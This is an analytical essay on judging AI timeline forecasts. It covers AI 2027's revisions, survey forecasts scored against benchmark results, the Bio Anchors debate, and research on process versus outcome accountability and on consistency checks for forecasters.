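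The 65% figure depends heavily on how the predictions are combined. It is an average across categories, but averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, largely because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model path in which superhuman coding arrived on the scenario's schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the misdrawn graph. Readers who had relied on the graph would therefore count as a clear miss the same prediction that those who had run the model would count as a success.

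The group also found that it had overestimated one of its inputs, how much AI was speeding up programmers at the start of 2025. It explained in a reply to a reader that METR's study finding a slowdown had not yet come out. That is a fair excuse for the estimate, although the group could have given a wider uncertainty range for such a poorly measured quantity.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median date for an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 since the previous quarter. He shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of new measurements. He also cut the horizon such an AI would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. Critics can check the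 doubling time against data, but the cut in the required horizon is mostly judgment.

By August, the same team estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI progress was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's biggest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and China had not consolidated its AI projects as predicted. The team had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise from 65% does not reflect AI progress alone.

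In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this at less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also began looking for the fault in their model.

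A large update is reasonable if an event happens after a model gave it less than a 4% chance. Here, though, the event is an estimate, which could be wrong. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at only about 1.2.

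The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in a November comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain later.

Critics grading *AI 2027* would have called it too fast in February and might have called it too slow in November, although the document had not changed. Titotal's objection that its main curve reaches infinity from any starting point had not changed either.

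### Errors in both directions

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest about the coming year. They were mostly junior, expected powerful AI soon and worried about it. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RE-Bench** (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
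| **SWE-bench Verified** (software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| **Cybench** (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| **OSWorld** (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| **FrontierMath** (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| **Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI** | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| **Americans naming technology as the top US problem** | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

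Respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern but underestimated hacking scores and revenue, so neither "too optimistic" nor "too cautious" describes their forecasts overall. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations to find out why. On Cybench, the hacking benchmark, some respondents had not extrapolated the trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. On SWE-bench, Epoch AI found the arguments for a higher score sound and suspected that chance might explain the rest of the error, so it advised against updating much.

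Replacing a wrong input with the correct one can show how much of a forecast's error came from that input. The revenue forecasts started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, to $30.4 billion. In proportional terms, the outdated input and the underestimated growth each account for roughly half of the error.

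The median RE-Bench forecast was close to the result, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks in the table. Some respondents had predicted scores above the benchmark's apparent maximum of about 1.8. The result also came from one model on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher.

Question wording caused more trouble for Cotra. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel, but it was nowhere near being able to organize a wedding. One of her 20% tasks was writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science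 venue. AI had proved more than a dozen open results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to publish. Cotra counted the task as achieved in spirit because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

Her probabilities implied about five successes by December, and she judged that about four had already occurred by mid-August. That fits her impression that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but ten related tasks can't establish it. She declined to automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

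The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate can't show whether the predictions were well calibrated, because bold predictions should fail often and these, unlike Cotra's, came without probabilities.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 94% by September. He gives two main reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% corresponds to a later rise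 from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Forecasting between the two trends was reasonable given the evidence he had, but he could have avoided the arithmetic mistake at the time.

Todd's forecasts of time horizons held up better, and his revenue forecast may prove too high. AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and producing new ideas. Better data on past benchmark scores would not have corrected this assumption about how AI works.

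Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* traces one forecaster's error to a single wrong estimate. The forecaster had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, but it was around 20 times longer. Correcting the estimate changes the forecast for easy-to-check tasks far more than for work whose quality is hard to check.

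## Whether a sound method can excuse a wrong forecast

A reviewer who traces a miss to one wrong input may decide that the forecast was otherwise good. The best-known argument about whether that is fair concerns Bio Anchors, a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The report centred AI timelines on the 2050s, and its critics believe it led the funder to treat AI safety as less urgent than it was.

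### One wrong input in Bio Anchors

Cotra treated the date of transformative AI as a question about computing power. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations. She made several guesses at how many calculations it would take to train a transformative system, most of them by comparison with biology, and took a weighted average. One guess started from the computing power of a human brain. Another, 10⁴⁵, was the number of calculations in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. She then estimated the growth of "effective compute", which is the number of calculations developers can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the requirement.

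Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that this structure held up. AI improved mainly through more computing power and measurable gains in efficiency, and Cotra predicted the growth in spending fairly well. But she and Tom Davidson, who published a successor model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox, using data from Epoch AI, put the real figure at 10.7-fold.

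Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At the two growth rates that takes

12/log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12/log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

This division is too simple to reproduce Cotra's own dates, but it shows how a growth rate can move a forecast by a decade.

On a log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Cotra and Davidson estimated this progress at 1.3 times a year, and Epoch AI estimated it at 3. Cotra warned in 2020 that she had done "very little research" on it. She relied mainly on one paper about AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered this figure because researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative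 system that nobody had built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and AlexNet's task was easy.

If she had kept the paper's figure, she would still have forecast that effective compute would grow only about 4.7 times a year. Her adjustment therefore explains a little under a third of the error on algorithms, and the choice of evidence explains the rest.

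With Crox's corrections, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030, which Alexander counts in favour of the original approach. But the new growth rates alone moved the date only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from an estimate, much harder to check than a growth rate, that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

Two critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in passing, while making a different objection, that the algorithmic forecast was based on a single paper and very little of Cotra's time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing with two more years of data, expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs that should have been ranges. In the simple division above, someone who thought 1.3 and 3 equally likely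 for algorithmic progress would have given even odds to 22 years and 13 years. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

### The case that the method was never sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, rejected Bio Anchors when it was new. He distrusted the biological comparisons and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He now holds that readers should judge a forecast only by whether its steps are valid and its conclusion accurate. He argues that any institution can commission a long report full of equations, and that people who reward the appearance of rigour will get that instead of the truth.

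A critic replying to Alexander's review argued that the flaws were visible in 2020. Multiplying rough guesses works if each guess is roughly right. If five factors are each off by about a factor of two, in random directions, the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. But one guess with no connection to reality ruins the product. The critic's example was the evolutionary estimate, in which more than 90% of the computation comes from nematodes.

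Alexander had answered this in advance by noting that the highest and lowest estimates cancel, so removing them hardly changes the date. The critic still objected that an economist who averaged in a small chance of the Second Coming and a small chance of an alien landing would lose the reader's trust on everything else, even if the two cancelled. That is a fair reason for distrust, but it did not locate the error, which came mostly from the estimate of algorithmic progress and very little from the nematodes.

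Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that if Cotra's spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, people are probably choosing inputs to suit a date they already believe. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls putting his own inputs into the spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Admirers of the model can take this as a sign that its structure was useful. Kokotajlo replied to Yudkowsky that working with the model had changed his intuitions, which is possible but hard to confirm from memory.

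Another flaw attracted attention only in 2026, when Alexander repeated a comment by David Schneider-Joseph in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Her reference points included how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph noted that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they were little evidence about the state of AI in 2020. Anyone could have made this objection before the outcome was known, yet Alexander, who had reviewed the report years before, had never heard it. Reviewers can miss flaws in a forecast's method, and a surprising outcome gives them a reason to check it again.

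If accuracy is the only standard, it applies to Yudkowsky's own statements too. In a December 2025 discussion, a commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had bet at even odds in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky also wrote in December 2022 that children conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which the commenter read as a median of late 2028. The commenter argued that if these dates prove much too early, Cotra deserves some credit for resisting them.

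Yudkowsky replied that his real answer to Cotra had been that nobody knew, and that he had said her timelines were too long only when pressed for a direction. But that prediction is easy to get right. Cotra's own model gave, by definition, a 50% chance of arrival before its median, so even someone who was certain of it would earn a likelihood ratio of only two.

Yudkowsky's reasons need the same scrutiny as hers. Alexander reads him as arguing that AI would arrive early either because deep learning paid off quickly or because researchers found something better, and thinks the first happened. The critic who replied to Alexander counts the reasoning models of 2024 as at least part of the shift Yudkowsky expected.

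### A verdict before the event

Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it everywhere it was profitable. There is no agreement that such software exists yet, and growth statistics may not quickly show whether it does, because the definition depends on hypothetical use. Critics are therefore judging Bio Anchors largely against newer forecasts, which may also be wrong. The AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted.

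If transformative AI arrives by today's median forecast date, someone who gave that a 50% chance in 2020 will have assigned it more than five times the probability Cotra did. Her forecast will have been closer than those of most of her present critics if it arrives in 2045.

Some of Cotra's inputs can already be checked, which allows a better comparison. In her model, training runs cost $1 billion by 2025. Two years after her forecast, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and that of 2030 only $100 million. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra was too high by a factor of about 2.5, while the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was too low by a factor of about 11, so she deserves credit on the results alone, whatever the merits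 of her method.

### Excuses for failed predictions

Defenders of a failed forecast can nearly always find something it got right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' predictions over many years. He reported in a 1998 paper and in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts whose predictions had failed often insisted they had been nearly right, or right but early.

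Tetlock gives an example in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. In the 1980s, American conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change, and liberals feared that Ronald Reagan was pushing it back towards Stalinism. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, but afterwards almost everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives, for instance, decided that American pressure had forced the Soviets to transform.

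"The model was right except for one parameter" could easily be an excuse of this kind, since someone defending a model with several inputs can always find one to blame. The defence of Bio Anchors is better than that because Cotra named algorithmic progress as her least researched input before anyone knew the result, and other people later measured that progress.

How a forecaster responds to a surprise is also informative. Tetlock compared how far experts revised their estimates after a surprise with how far their earlier odds implied they should. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") moved about 59% of that distance. Those committed to one big idea ("hedgehogs") moved 19%, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way. If an expert's own odds implied a fall from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would stop at about 62% and a typical hedgehog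 at about 74%. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, which suggests she thought her original forecast needed correction.

### Rewarding method and rewarding accuracy

Organizations face the same question when they decide how to judge their staff. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) presents the arguments for judging by method and by results. Judging people by results rewards and punishes them for luck. In laboratory experiments, people who had to justify their methods gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to keep putting money into failing projects. But participants in most of those experiments did not know what the evaluators would count as a good method, so they had to think broadly. A real organization usually has an approved procedure. Staff can follow it as a ritual and, after a failure, say that they did everything the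 rules required.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested the two approaches in a geopolitical forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to one of three systems, working alone or in teams, and offered them 137 questions. Everyone had the same 90 minutes of training in base rates, searching for information, updating and post-mortems.

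The outcome group was accountable only for accuracy. The process group was accountable only for method. Half of their score came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating often and linking to sources, and the other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of the group's written reasoning. A hybrid group was equally accountable for accuracy and method.

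The table gives the accuracy of each group's average forecast as a Brier score. These scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 to 2. The last column shows how often raters changed their own forecasts after reading a participant's reasoning.

| Judged on | Brier score | Raters who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Process** | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| **Both** | 0.297 | 9.9% |
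| **Outcome** | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The outcome group's score was about 16% better than the process group's. Among individuals the difference was small, and on a second measure of accuracy it was not statistically significant. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones.

The process group gave better explanations. Its comments persuaded more readers to change their forecasts, and 85% of such changes across all groups were improvements. The hybrid group kept most of both advantages.

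Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for a comparison group judged on outcomes. This result is weaker evidence because the forecasters with no accountability used a separate platform, had no training and, as the researchers caution, were not randomly assigned to that condition.

The experiment counts heavily against the view that attention to results spoils judgment. It does not justify resulting, because the outcome group learned from scores on dozens of questions, with about three resolving each month. Someone forecasting when transformative AI will arrive gets no such practice. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold where feedback is scarcer, and they tested only one version of process accountability.

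### How a process standard earns trust

Chang and colleagues' process score was more credible than most because they built half of it from behaviour that predicted accuracy. During the experiment, forecasters who reported using more of the recommended practices were also more accurate in all three groups. Raters who did not know the forecasters' accuracy gave higher marks to the reasoning of more accurate forecasters, with a correlation of 0.27.

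These relationships are real but weak. Reported use of the practices, the type of accountability and teamwork together explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Forecasters rewarded for good practice were also less accurate than those rewarded for results. One likely reason is that rewarding signs of careful work, such as links and long comments, increases those signs more than it increases care.

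Research on AI forecasting systems has found a similar pattern when forecasts are judged only on their logical consistency. A forecaster who gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election has made a mistake, whoever wins. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured such mistakes by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. They used ten checks and compared the results with Brier scores on resolved questions.

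More consistent systems were generally more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions. The best single check, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.92, was whether the chance of two events both happening equalled the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Other checks were unreliable. Carlsmith's argument about predictable updates relies on the rule that today's estimate should equal the average of possible later ones, but how well systems followed that rule had almost no relationship with accuracy on questions drawn from news articles. The study covered only a few systems, and part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

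Paleka and colleagues then adjusted one system's forecasts to make them more consistent. The system improved on the checks they had targeted, but its accuracy and its results on the other checks did not reliably improve. As a target, consistency is easy to meet without knowing anything about the world, since a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass several of the checks perfectly. Consistency is still useful for finding errors in forecasts that will not resolve for years, and the researchers built a set of 3,000 checks for that purpose, on questions about events up to 2028.

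Defenders of process can use outcomes to validate a method over many forecasts without judging any single forecast by its outcome. If forecasters who look up base rates are more accurate over several hundred questions than those who don't, someone who looked them up and was wrong still used the better method, and one miss barely changes the evidence for it.

That defence does not yet apply to Bio Anchors, because forecasts of its type have almost no track record. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists earlier attempts to date human-level AI from the computing power of the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Of these dates, only Moravec's original 2010 has passed, and human-level AI had not arrived by then.
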